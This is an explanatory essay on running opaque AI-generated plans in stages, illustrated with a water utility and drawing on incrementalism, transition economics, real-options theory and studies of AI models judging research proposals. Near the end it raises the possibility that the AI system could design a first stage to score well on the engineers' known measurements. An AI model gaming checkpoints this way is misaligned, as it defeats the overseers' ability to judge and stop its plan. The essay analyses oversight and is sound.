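# Carrying out AI-generated plans in stages when nobody can evaluate the whole plan

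## What is an opaque plan, and why run it in stages?

A plan is opaque when the people who must carry it out cannot evaluate its reasoning or consequences. Soldiers, patients and building contractors have always followed instructions they could not justify, but usually somebody else understood the plan, such as the general staff, the surgeon or the structural engineer. An AI system may produce a plan that nobody understands, including the experts its users would normally consult. One proposal is to carry out such a plan in stages and examine the results of each stage before starting the next.

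A plan here is an ordered set of instructions together with the end state they are meant to bring about. The operators are the people who carry out the plan and have the authority to stop it. A stage is a part of the plan that they carry out between two reviews. A checkpoint is a review between stages at which the operators may continue, change course or stop. If nobody at a review can stop the work, it is only a progress meeting.

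Suppose an AI system gives a water utility a two-stage plan. In the first stage, the utility replaces its valves and control software. In the second, it reroutes the supply and closes the old reservoirs. The utility's engineers understand how to carry out each instruction, but they do not understand why the new network should supply the town better than the present one, or what would happen in a dry summer without the reservoirs. The AI system only plans and people do the work, an arrangement whose safety benefits researchers dispute. The plan has one checkpoint, after the valves and software are installed and before anyone touches the reservoirs.

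### Three ways to be in the dark

The engineers may be unable to follow the AI system's reasoning. Its argument might depend on a simulation with more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind, or the system might give no argument at all. Running the first stage will not explain why the plan works, but a good result can make the explanation matter less. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. The engineers would still not know under what conditions the plan would stop working. A network that performs well in a wet spring, for reasons nobody knows, might not perform well in a drought.

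Being unable to predict the consequences is a different problem. An engineer can follow every step of an argument about pressure and flow and still not know how an old pipe will respond to the new load. A trial helps most with this problem, because it gives the operators an observation in place of a guess. It helps only with consequences that appear during the trial, at the trial's scale, and in something the operators measure.

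Anthropic makes a related distinction about its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to correct misbehavior in other models. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, the company accepts that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks checked by flawed human judgment, because errors go undetected. It considers its own agents comparatively safe because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. Those agents also get many attempts, each of which involves training a model for about half an hour and testing it, whereas a water utility gets roughly one attempt at closing its reservoirs.

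Finally, the engineers may be unable to judge whether the end state is good. Suppose they knew for certain that the new network would lower bills and reduce leaks but leave less stored water if a source fails. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a town should pay for a reserve it may never need, and the engineers can't determine that by measuring the network. A trial can help somewhat, because people sometimes find out what they think of an arrangement by living with it, but seeing more of an outcome doesn't give operators a standard for judging it if they have none.

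### How well anyone can judge a plan on paper

Staging would be wasted effort if the operators, or a second AI system working for them, could read a plan and tell whether it was sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on this from research planning. It tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

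Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. For the final test, they kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about after the discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

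To estimate how well people do, they compared that researcher's preference with scores from the two colleagues who had rated the same material but had not joined that discussion. The scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The other models ranged down to about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than chance.

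The human figure is too high to apply to plans in general, because it comes from pairs that the selection had made easy to judge. Before discussion, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, the researchers agreed with their colleagues 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when they were strongly confident, and still around chance otherwise. Operators who receive a single plan cannot set it aside for being hard to judge.

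The models' mistakes are relevant to a utility that might ask one AI system to vet another's plan. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's stated probabilities moved by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. The utility should expect the plan it receives to answer the brief neatly, whether or not the plan is good. More thinking did help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

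None of this makes plans impossible to judge. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader worked out that the researchers had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and one of the paper's authors conceded that the fair comparison was between models and pairs of researchers who had talked, not researchers in general. A utility would spend months on a decision like this one. Because the test had only 92 pairs, each model's score also has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The test measures agreement, and nobody ran the proposals to see which turned out better, so confident experts could have agreed with one another and been wrong. However, the researchers were reading proposals in or near their own field and in a familiar format, which puts them in a better position than the water engineers.

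A model that vets proposals can also approve far too many of them. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of those they considered weak. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the weak proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones.

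Baig and colleagues also transcribed the paired discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both had found the text confusing. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Although the list was not compiled with opaque plans in mind, it corresponds loosely to the engineers' three difficulties of following the plan, predicting its results and saying what would count as good. Researchers can clear up a misreading by talking, and they can settle whether a technique carries over by running an experiment, but neither will make them care equally about novelty.

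### What the operators can do

Short of carrying out the whole plan on trust, the engineers have four options.

They can refuse. This is sensible when the present network works tolerably and a failure would leave people without water, and it requires no knowledge of the plan. But without that knowledge, a utility that refuses every plan it cannot evaluate will reject good plans as well as bad ones. Refusal also lets a deteriorating network get worse.

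They can wait until somebody understands the plan. The jump in agreement after the paired discussions suggests that even a little more study can help, at least for people who end up confident. Waiting makes sense if that understanding is likely to come, for instance because the utility has commissioned its own model of the network. It makes less sense if the plan depends on more interactions than any person could follow. While they wait, the valves age and a plan drawn up for this year's demand goes out of date.

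The engineers can ask the AI system for a simpler plan whose logic they can check themselves. It may be less effective, since the complications of the original may be what made it good, and they can't tell how much less effective without knowing how well the original would have worked. If the loss is small, this is probably the best of the four options, because the engineers can use their own judgment to decide. They do need to make sure that the plan itself is simpler and not just its description, because if they read a clear summary and then carry out the original instructions, they are no better placed than before.

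Or they can proceed in stages, replacing the valves and software first and deciding about the reservoirs only after seeing how the network behaves. This leaves the other options open, since the engineers could keep studying the plan while the first stage runs, and they could refuse the second stage or ask for a simpler version.

### The case for stages

Engineers who pause after the first stage can still continue exactly as they would have if they were carrying out the plan in one go. They can also leave the reservoirs open if the review finds problems. As long as the review takes few resources, the pause doesn't harm the plan, and they use this option sensibly, they cannot expect to do worse by having it.

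The argument against refusing depends on how much the utility puts at risk. If the engineers stop at the checkpoint, they lose the cost of the first stage plus the exit cost, which is the cost of stopping, including restoring or replacing whatever the first stage changed. If they continue and the plan is sound, they get its full benefit a little late. So when the first stage is cheap and easy to undo, even a modest chance of a better water supply may justify starting, although the prospect of a town without a reserve weighs heavily against it.

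At a checkpoint, the operators can observe signals, meaning anything that bears on whether the plan is sound. Some signals exist only after someone has acted, so waiting cannot produce them. For example, two researchers who disagree about whether a technique will carry over to new settings could talk all week without finding out.

Unlike asking for a simpler plan, staging keeps the full quality of the original. This matters more if AI systems' plans keep getting harder to follow. Operators who insist on understanding a plan would then have to refuse more plans, wait longer, or settle for simple plans that are increasingly worse than the best available. Staging only requires operators to recognize a bad result, which may not get harder even as the reasoning behind the plans does.

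That is about as strong as the case gets, and the water utility meets its conditions only in part. The new valves and software might work perfectly whether or not the rerouting is a good idea, so the engineers would reach the checkpoint having learned nothing about the stage that worries them. Going back might be expensive if contractors have scrapped the old valves. Closing the reservoirs could be irreversible, meaning that the utility cannot undo it at an acceptable cost, for example if it sells the land. The work has only two stages, and most of what could go wrong would happen in the second, after the only checkpoint.

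## Is cutting a plan into stages the same as deciding in small steps?

Since the middle of the last century, political scientists and philosophers have defended incrementalism, which means making policy by small changes to the present state, each compared with a few close alternatives. They started from much the same worry as the engineers, that nobody can work out in advance what a large change to a complicated system will do. But they mostly would not have approved of running an opaque plan in stages, because a stage is not a step in their sense.

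### Lindblom's two methods

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. The official could first rank everything that matters, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings. They would then survey every possible policy, from abolishing markets to lifting all public controls, use economic theory to predict what each would do, and pick the one that achieved the most. Lindblom called this the root method because the analysis goes back to fundamentals every time.

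Or the official could try to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals and ignore the rest for now. The official would compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, and expect to face the same problem again soon. Lindblom called this the branch method, or successive limited comparisons. He thought that the root method worked only for very simple problems and that most officials with complex problems already used the branch method.

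The root method treats a policy as good if it is the best means to an agreed end. But people often can't separate means from ends. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a university teaching page, gives the example of traffic congestion, where some people support public transport for its own sake. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a policy passes under the branch method if analysts can agree on it, even when they disagree about its purpose. The branch method also leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the theory, Lindblom accepted this because he believed every important interest has a watchdog who will speak up for it.

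Lindblom expected small steps to prevent serious lasting mistakes. *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a post on the defense-procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his reasons in full. An official who has taken many similar steps knows roughly what the next one will do. A small step doesn't require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, since the official never expects it to settle the problem. With each new step, the official can also test the predictions behind earlier ones. And the official can often correct a mistake sooner than if the steps were larger and further apart.

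Critics complained that this was a poor substitute for proper analysis. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied that they were comparing his method with something nobody could do, since complete analysis of a complex problem was never possible. Analysts always leave something out, he argued, and it is better to choose the omissions deliberately. *Lindblom's lament*, a later article on incrementalism, grants that by then he had some justification for saying that most policy problems left no alternative. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) separates Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis from his argument for small steps, and finds that the critique has stood up well. Accepting that nobody will ever fully analyze its plan therefore doesn't commit the utility to accepting small steps as the remedy.

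The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He wanted politics to have the critical spirit of natural science, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. He opposed what he called utopian engineering, which works toward a blueprint of the ideal society. He favored piecemeal social engineering, which China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* describes as continual and often minor adjustments in response to what people want. Popper thought that reformers who change everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, and so learn little from failure.

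Popper's objection to blueprints still applies when they are carried out slowly. Someone who decides on the ideal society first and then approaches it in twenty careful stages is still a utopian engineer, because the blueprint determines every stage. An AI system's plan comes with an end state, so the utility is closer to the people Popper was criticizing than to the ones he was defending.

### What the argument takes for granted

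The case for small steps assumes that people compare each step with close alternatives and understand what they are choosing, that errors show quickly, and that someone can correct them. The two halves of the water plan meet these conditions to very different degrees.

The engineers can compare the new valves with close alternatives, such as replacing half of them or buying from another manufacturer. But they can compare them only as valves, because they don't know what the later rerouting will require and so can't tell which substitutes would still work in the plan. With the reservoirs, they can't even be sure what counts as a close alternative. Closing one might be a milder version of closing them all, or it might remove the one that the others depend on in an emergency.

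The utility's understanding is split in the same way. It has replaced valves for decades and knows how such jobs go wrong, but nobody there has ever rerouted a town's entire supply. The watchdogs can't make up for this lack of experience. The fire service would certainly object if it knew that the plan would lower the pressure at its hydrants in a dry August, but it can't understand the plan any better than the engineers can.

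A trial may reveal a faulty valve within days, but it can reveal a shortage of stored water only in a dry summer. If a sufficiently dry summer comes on average once in ten years, and each year is independent, a two-year trial has a 19% chance of including one and a five-year trial has a 41% chance. Either trial would probably end with everyone pleased, even though it hadn't tested the main danger.

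Mistakes with the valves are also much easier to correct than mistakes with the reservoirs. According to the University of Utah page, policymakers should enlarge their future options and avoid burning "the bridges in front of us". Selling the reservoir land would reduce those options. So Lindblom's reasoning gives good support to replacing the valves, which nobody was very worried about, but very little to closing the reservoirs.

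### Steps and slices

Even a plan that met all four conditions would differ from a series of small decisions. Lindblom's official takes a step because it looks better than staying put, and the step is worth taking even if no others follow. A stage of an opaque plan is part of a single design, and its purpose may depend on a later stage. For example, the new valves might not benefit the town until the rerouting is done.

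This makes a disappointing result hard to interpret. An incrementalist who tries a small change and sees no improvement would naturally drop it. But if the engineers see no improvement after the first stage, the plan may be bad, or it may be going exactly as intended. If they stop whenever a stage brings no benefit of its own, they will reject every plan whose benefits come late, but if they excuse every disappointing stage, the checkpoint has no effect on whether they continue.

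Two hikers in fog both want to get as high as they can. One takes a step only if the ground rises. This hiker will never walk off a cliff, but will stop at the top of the first small hill. The other has directions to a much higher summit across a valley and has to walk downhill for an hour to get there. The first hiker's rule can't be used to check those directions, because it rejects any route that goes downhill, whether it leads to the summit or into a swamp. Similarly, an AI system's plan may be valuable because it leads somewhere that a series of obvious improvements would never reach. But some plans that nobody can understand may be long lists of small improvements, and the first hiker's rule would work well for those.

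The two methods also differ in what people are left with if they stop early. Each step Lindblom's official takes produces a working policy, so the official can stop after any of them. If the utility stops partway, it might have control software tuned to the flows of a network it never builds, and that software could run the existing pipes worse than the old system did.

The two also differ in what people learn from a wrong prediction. Lindblom's official predicts what a step will do and revises a belief about the economy if the prediction fails. The engineers can ask the AI system for a forecast and check it against the meters. But if the forecast is wrong, they don't know which assumption about the network produced it, so they learn that something is wrong but not what to change.

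American weapons programs show that an organization can divide a plan into many stages and still decide very little in small steps. At a formal milestone called Milestone B, officials have to present fixed requirements, a lifetime cost estimate and a detailed plan for the system's upkeep. Acquisition Talk complains that from then on the process treats every uncertainty as settled, and that almost any later change is acceptable as long as it looks like a technical or cost problem in carrying out the plan. The blog argues that the Pentagon probably would not have gone ahead with the F-35 fighter in 2001 had it known how the program would stand in 2020, yet the program survives every challenge. This is one unsympathetic critic's view, but the utility could end up in the same position, reviewing the work every month without ever asking again whether it wants the new network.

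Staging can still give the engineers some option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later with more information. This benefit doesn't depend on Lindblom's argument for small steps, and it can exist even for a design he would have refused to start.

### Would a new plan at every checkpoint help?

The engineers might try to return to the incremental method by discarding the rest of the plan at each checkpoint. They would give the AI system a description of the current network and all their measurements, then ask it what to do next. They would close the reservoirs only if that still looked best after the valves were in.

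That is an improvement, because new information can change the design and the original plan no longer has authority merely because it came first. But the AI system still makes the new choice, and the engineers can't evaluate the second plan any better than the first. The experienced researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about proposals in their own field, so it would be optimistic to expect water engineers to compare several unfamiliar networks reliably.

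Asking for a new plan at each checkpoint also creates a problem that Lindblom's official never had. If every plan the system writes starts with an expensive stage and delivers its benefits at the end, a utility might go through one expensive first stage after another and never reach the benefits. Evidence from the first stage also loses some of its value when the design changes, because it is about a network the utility no longer intends to build.

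The engineers could turn staging into deciding in small steps by telling the AI system to propose only steps that are worth taking even if nothing follows them, and that the engineers can compare with two or three alternatives. The utility would then be muddling through in Lindblom's sense, with the AI system suggesting each step. It would also give up every plan that makes the network worse before making it better. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a network that works tolerably, but the engineers can't have both the full protection of small steps and the full benefit of a design that small steps could not reach.

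### Objections to small steps

In "Muddling Through—'Science' or Inertia?", his 1964 reply to Lindblom, the policy scientist Yehezkel Dror criticized muddling through as conservative. A method that considers only small changes to the present arrangement will tend to keep that arrangement. That is fine when the arrangement works, but not when it is failing. If a utility's pipes are wearing out faster than it can patch them, for example, every small change may be inadequate.

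Blokland replies in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* that critics have confused small steps with conservatism, since the size of a step doesn't determine the pace or direction of change. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. This answers the complaint about speed, but it doesn't help when every small step makes things worse before a larger change makes them better, because someone who rejects each step will never reach the improvement.

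An institution that prefers small steps may still take large ones. Robinson's *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes research by True, Jones and Baumgartner on United States federal budgets, which found more tiny changes and more very large ones than expected, and fewer in between. This pattern can't show whether the large changes turned out well. But a utility that puts off an overhaul for years may end up doing it after a water main bursts, with much less time for reviews.

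The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed combining small steps with fundamental choices that set a direction. The small steps prepare for those choices or work out their details. In this approach, which he called mixed scanning, decision-makers look over a wide range of options in little detail and then study a few closely. Etzioni compared this to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky roughly and another that zooms in on whatever the first picks up. Decision-makers also need rules for dividing their effort between the two levels, and for changing the division when circumstances change.

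For the utility, the wide view would mean asking, before anyone buys a valve, whether the town wants to live without a large reserve of water. Engineers and residents can discuss that question without understanding the hydraulics, and it would never come up in a review of the valves. A defender of Lindblom would answer that people know least about such broad questions. An opaque plan makes this worse, because the engineers may not recognize which choices are fundamental. The choice about the reservoirs is an obvious candidate, but a setting in the new control software could commit the town to just as much.

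Paul Schulman, another political scientist, argued in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) that some policies are indivisible, using crewed space exploration as his main case. Robinson explains that a government can start a welfare program as a small pilot and expand it, but a space program needs a large investment before it can do anything. According to the bookseller Powell's, a later book by Schulman argues that many policies fail because their resources fall short of the scale their objectives require, though it also explores the special hazards of working at large scale. On Schulman's view, a cautious first stage can cause a plan to fail by being too small.

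But NASA went to the Moon in stages. It flew the Mercury and Gemini missions before Apollo, and learned from them how to keep people alive in orbit and how to bring two spacecraft together. Schulman found that the commitment of money and organization was indivisible. A program that requires such a commitment can still have early stages that teach its operators a great deal about the later ones. Staging has an advantage here over incrementalism, which would have had trouble justifying a space program at all.

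*The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) raises a more troubling possibility, that being halfway through a change can be worse than either not starting or finishing. It models a planned economy that frees only some of its markets. Producers may charge private firms any price, but state firms only the low official price. A private builder can then buy timber that a state factory needs to make railway wagons, even if the factory would put it to better use, because the factory isn't allowed to offer more. The wagons don't get built, and total output can fall.

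Something like this happened in the Soviet Union. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) described firms across the country refusing to produce and trade at state prices, including Lithuanians who would not sell meat to the Russians. They considered other explanations for the collapse and found none completely persuasive. Trade with Eastern Europe, for instance, shrank by 25% in 1990, but observers often date the downturn to 1988 and 1989, when that trade was still strong.

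China is the obvious reply. In *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, Lin, Cai and Li note that China began reforming at the end of 1978 without a well-designed blueprint, made partial, often experimental changes, and then grew extraordinarily fast, though with worsening cycles of boom and bust. An article that the IMF (2004) published, partly about American advice to Iraq, argues generally for moving step by step because reformers don't know how to reach their goal, while a comprehensive blueprint presumes that they do.

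Murphy and colleagues had said their model explained both the Russian failure and the Chinese success, so China doesn't refute them. *Reform without Losers*, by Lau, Qian and Roland, helps explain the difference. China kept enforcing the old plan while it freed trade alongside it, which protected the people who relied on the old arrangements. But *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) shows that if the government only partly controls the old system, traders can exploit the gap between the two systems and the losses may return.

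A half-built water network could go wrong in a similar way. If the districts on the new mains run at higher pressure and draw on the same source as everyone else, they may take water from the districts still on the old mains, including the one with the hospital. An engineer who saw this at the checkpoint could reasonably conclude that the plan was a mistake, even though the shortage came from stopping halfway. The Chinese remedy would be to guarantee the old districts their supply until the change was complete, if the utility can control the flows well enough to do so.

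### Plans that cannot usefully be divided

Any plan can be given checkpoints, but a checkpoint is useful only if the operators can still stop there without unacceptable losses and have by then learned something about the rest of the plan.

Some plans fail because people learn nothing from the early stages about the later ones. This happens when the whole benefit appears at the end and everything before it is routine work that would go equally well under a good plan or a bad one. A high threshold alone doesn't cause this problem, as the space program shows. Other plans fail because stopping halfway leaves people worse off than either finishing or never starting, and nobody can protect them in the meantime. Still others put nearly all their danger into one irreversible step, and reviewers may learn little about that step until after it has been taken.

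As the AI system wrote it, the water plan has the first and last of these faults and may have the second, so dividing it differently might help. Fan and Woo (2009), in *The Parallel Partial Progression (PPP) Approach to Institutional Transformation in Transition Economies*, argue that making partial reforms fit together matters more than putting them in the right order, and reject the popular view that China succeeded because of the order of its reforms. To follow this advice, the utility could give one district the new valves, software and routes all at once, while leaving its reservoir full but disconnected. The engineers would then see a small version of the finished network rather than unfinished parts of the full one.

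How much the engineers would learn from a trial in one district depends on how the plan works. If each district benefits separately, one district is a fair sample of the town. If the benefit comes from balancing demand across every district at once, the trial might fail even though the full network would succeed. Because the engineers don't understand the plan, they don't know which is true, and they may not be able to tell whether they can divide it.

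## What is a checkpoint worth?

A trial in one district would cost the utility money and delay any benefit to the rest of the town. To decide whether the trial is worth running, the engineers need to put a value on being able to stop. Economists do this with real-options theory, which they adapted from finance and have applied mostly to investments such as factories, oil fields and research programs.

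### A right without an obligation

In finance, a call option is the right to buy something, usually a share, at a fixed price within a certain period. Suppose an investor pays $5 for the right to buy a share at $100. If the share rises to $130, the investor buys it and gains $25 after subtracting the $5. If it falls to $60, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the $5.

Companies can hold similar rights over physical things, known as real options. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, trace the term to a 1977 paper by Myers and define an option as a right, but not an obligation, to take a specified action later at a specified cost. A utility whose contract obliges it to proceed with the rerouting therefore has no option. Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn against calling any collection of small projects an "options approach", since the projects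 may not give a company any clear rights.

A project in stages can be a chain of options. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes an oil company that first acquires reserves and later pays for wells. Acquiring the reserves gives it the right to drill, which it will use only if the oil price is high enough. To value the chain, the company works backward. It estimates what finished wells would be worth at each oil price, then decides at what price it would drill, and then decides what to pay for the reserves. The utility should likewise work out what it would do at the checkpoint before deciding whether to start.

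### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Environmental economists also developed the idea that deciding later has value. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected benefits of developing it with those of preserving it. They showed that this comparison favors development too much if development is irreversible and people may later learn what the wilderness is worth.

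The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if it is low. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to learn the ecological value can preserve the forest if the value is high and clear it otherwise. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing at the start to preserve the forest forever.

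Economists studying business investment developed a related idea, which Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book popularized. Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. A company that builds now gives up the chance to avoid a bad investment, and Pindyck counts that loss as part of the cost of building.

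*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains two ways to state the gain from waiting. If the company had to wait a year but could not look at the new price before building, it would expect to make about $273, which is the original $300 discounted for the year's delay. Looking at the price raises that to $386, so the information is worth nearly $114 to a company that is waiting anyway. This is the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. Compared with building at once, however, waiting gains only $86, because the delay costs about $27. This smaller figure is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. An engineer deciding whether a review is worth holding should use a net figure like theirs.

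In both examples, the news arrives whether or not anyone acts. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows that the advice can reverse when people learn only by doing the work. Suppose a project will pay $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year materials prices will bring the cost to either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Starting now gains 20 cents, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average.

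Now suppose that nobody knows how hard the job is. A first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing it. Otherwise the job needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so a conventional calculation gives an expected loss of 20 cents. But a company that quits if the first phase doesn't finish the job makes 40 cents on average, and it can find out whether the second phase is needed only by starting.

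The water utility faces both kinds of uncertainty. The price of pumps will change whether or not the engineers do anything, which is a reason to wait, but uncertainty about the old pipes is a reason to try a small part of the plan.

### The water plan in numbers

Suppose the first stage of the water plan costs $10 million and the second costs $90 million. The plan has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is, the finished network is worth $160 million, and if it isn't, the network is worth nothing. If the utility carries out the whole plan without a review, it spends $100 million for an expected return of $80 million. It should expect to lose $20 million, so it would do better to refuse.

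Now suppose a review after the first stage shows for certain whether the plan is sound. The utility spends 10 to find out. Half the time it stops there, and the other half it spends another 90 and receives 160, a gain of 70. The plan is now worth half of 70, minus 10, which is 25, so the utility should start it, though it should refuse the same plan without the review.

Real reviews make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the review gives the right answer, and suppose that it is equally reliable for sound and unsound plans. The utility continues only after a good review. It then gains 70 in the cases where the plan is sound and the review is right, and loses 90 where the plan is unsound and the review is wrong:

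Value = −10 + ½ × *q* × 70 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × 90 = 80*q* − 55

If the review is right 80% of the time, the plan is worth 9. If a hundred utilities each had such a plan, and half the plans were sound, the first stage would cost them 1,000 in total. Reviews would pass 40 of the sound plans and 10 of the unsound ones, and finishing these 50 would cost 4,500. The 40 sound plans would return 6,400, leaving 900, or 9 for each utility, even though the reviews misjudged 20 plans.

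The plan breaks even when *q* is 0.6875, so a review has to be right more than about two-thirds of the time to justify starting. Once the utility has spent the first 10, it should continue after a good review if *q* is above 0.5625, because the chance of receiving 160 is then worth more than the 90 still to pay. A review whose accuracy falls between these two values can therefore help engineers who have already started, but it doesn't justify starting.

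If the review is no better than a coin toss, the utility can still stop after the first of its two payments, but it has learned nothing about whether to continue. It loses 10 if it always stops and 20 if it always continues, so it should refuse the plan. Dividing the payments creates value only if the utility gets information in between that can change what it does next.

A review after the AI system's original first stage may be little more accurate than a coin toss. A trial in one district would cost more but might reveal more. If the review is right with probability *q* and the other figures stay the same, the utility could spend up to 80*q* − 45 on its first stage and still break even. That is 19 for a review that is right 80% of the time, 27 for one that is right 90% of the time, and nothing for one that is no better than a coin toss.

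Keisler and Mang (2010), in *Innovation Options and Organizational Capabilities*, reach similar conclusions with a more general model of product development. An option is valuable when the project is a close call and highly uncertain, and an experiment can resolve the uncertainty, since uncertainty that no experiment can resolve is just risk. The company also has to be good at learning from the experiment and able to drop the project cheaply. Keisler and Mang conclude that firms whose projects offer little option value may be better off without expensive arrangements for learning from experiments and stopping projects.

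The figures so far assume that an unsound plan only wastes money. A town that closes its reservoirs on bad advice could lose much more. With a review that is right 80% of the time, the utility has a 10% chance of finishing an unsound plan. Any further damage therefore reduces the plan's expected value by a tenth of that amount, and damage of 90 would wipe out the expected gain.

### When staged spending is not an option

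In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the business-school professors Adner and Levinthal complained that their colleagues were applying options theory too freely. An investor who holds an option on a share can simply wait and see, since nothing that investor does affects the share's value or its market price. A company developing a new technology has to "act and see", in their phrase, and its own efforts affect the results.

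Adner and Levinthal argue that a series of payments creates an option only if the company can abandon the project after bad results. In practice, abandoning a project is difficult because nobody can prove that it has failed for good. While a successful trial shows that a technology can work, an unsuccessful one shows only that it didn't work by that date, with that budget and for those customers, so somebody can always suggest another year or another market. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had agreed to end but that kept surviving.

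Their remedy is to decide at the outset what the project may try, how long it has, and what results will end it. They admit that a company that sticks to such rules will sometimes throw away a useful discovery because it wasn't the one the company was looking for.

In the water example, the plan's value depends heavily on whether the engineers stop after a bad review. If the review is right 80% of the time, a plan that gets a bad review has only a 20% chance of being sound, so continuing costs 90 for an expected return of 32. The plan is worth 9 if the engineers always stop after a bad review. If they continue after 31% of bad reviews, whether from pride or because someone has a persuasive excuse, it is worth nothing. If they always continue, they lose 20, the same as with no review.

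McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same issue, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, that Adner and Levinthal had defined options too narrowly. Researchers use the term for at least four things: a company's growth opportunities as a whole, a single project, a choice about a project, and a general way of thinking about strategy. In McGrath and colleagues' view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the company better access to them than others have.

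They also argue that a company can enlarge a project, shrink it or turn it to another use, as well as abandon it. Suppose the utility could stop after the first stage and still get a benefit worth 6 from the new valves. It stops half the time, so this would add an average of 3 and raise the staged plan's value from 9 to 12.

Their main objection is that a company writes its stopping criteria when it knows least about the project. They imagine an expedition up an unmapped river to look for gold. The captain has to steer around an island and may meet a waterfall. The gold turns out to be closer to the coast than anyone expected, so the company builds a railroad instead of using boats. Rules written before departure could not have covered all this.

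McGrath had also advised a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology. The team switched to small initial markets where it could test its assumptions cheaply. The company later shut the venture down as a separate business and merged it into an existing one, which was easier because it had spent less. This case supports McGrath and colleagues' claim that a company can change course without a fixed rule, but one case can't show how often companies do so.

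In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal distinguish an investment that secures a known set of later choices from an experiment that may turn up entirely new ones. They accuse their critics of treating the difficulty of stopping as only a problem of implementation. They argue that even a well-managed company has to give up some of its freedom to pursue what it discovers if it wants to stop efficiently.

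A later study of product innovation, *Real Options Logic Revisited*, measured some of these behaviors separately. Companies that invested in sequence had higher sales of new products. Starting with a small commitment had no direct effect on sales by itself, and neither did moving resources between projects. Companies that invest in sequence usually learn something between payments, so the result doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, in which dividing payments without learning anything is worth nothing. More broadly, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still describe the strategic value and proper use of real options as open challenges.

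### Does an opaque plan meet the conditions?

Adner and Levinthal's two conditions are that the signal doesn't depend on the people acting on it and that the stopping point is decided in advance. An opaque plan only partly meets the first. Rainfall and the town's demand for water don't depend on the engineers, but the new network's performance does. If pressure drops in the trial district, the engineers will adjust the pumps until it recovers. A good result at the checkpoint might then mean either that the plan is sound or that skilled people spent three months making up for its faults in one small district.

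However, an actor can need to act to get a signal without being able to influence the result. In Pindyck's example of the job of unknown difficulty, the company has to do the first phase to learn whether it needs the second, but it can't influence the answer. The utility could reduce its own influence on the trial's result by running the trial district exactly as it would run the whole town, with the same number of staff and no special repairs. The AI system could also influence the result if it knows what the engineers will measure, by designing a first stage that does well on those measurements.

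The engineers can decide in advance when to stop, even if they don't understand the plan well enough to know what should be happening halfway through. Before work begins, they can ask the AI system to predict particular readings, such as the pressure at ten hydrants and the nightly leakage, and agree to stop if the actual readings fall outside a stated range. The range has to be narrow enough that an unsound plan would probably produce readings outside it, and the engineers may need outside help to judge that.

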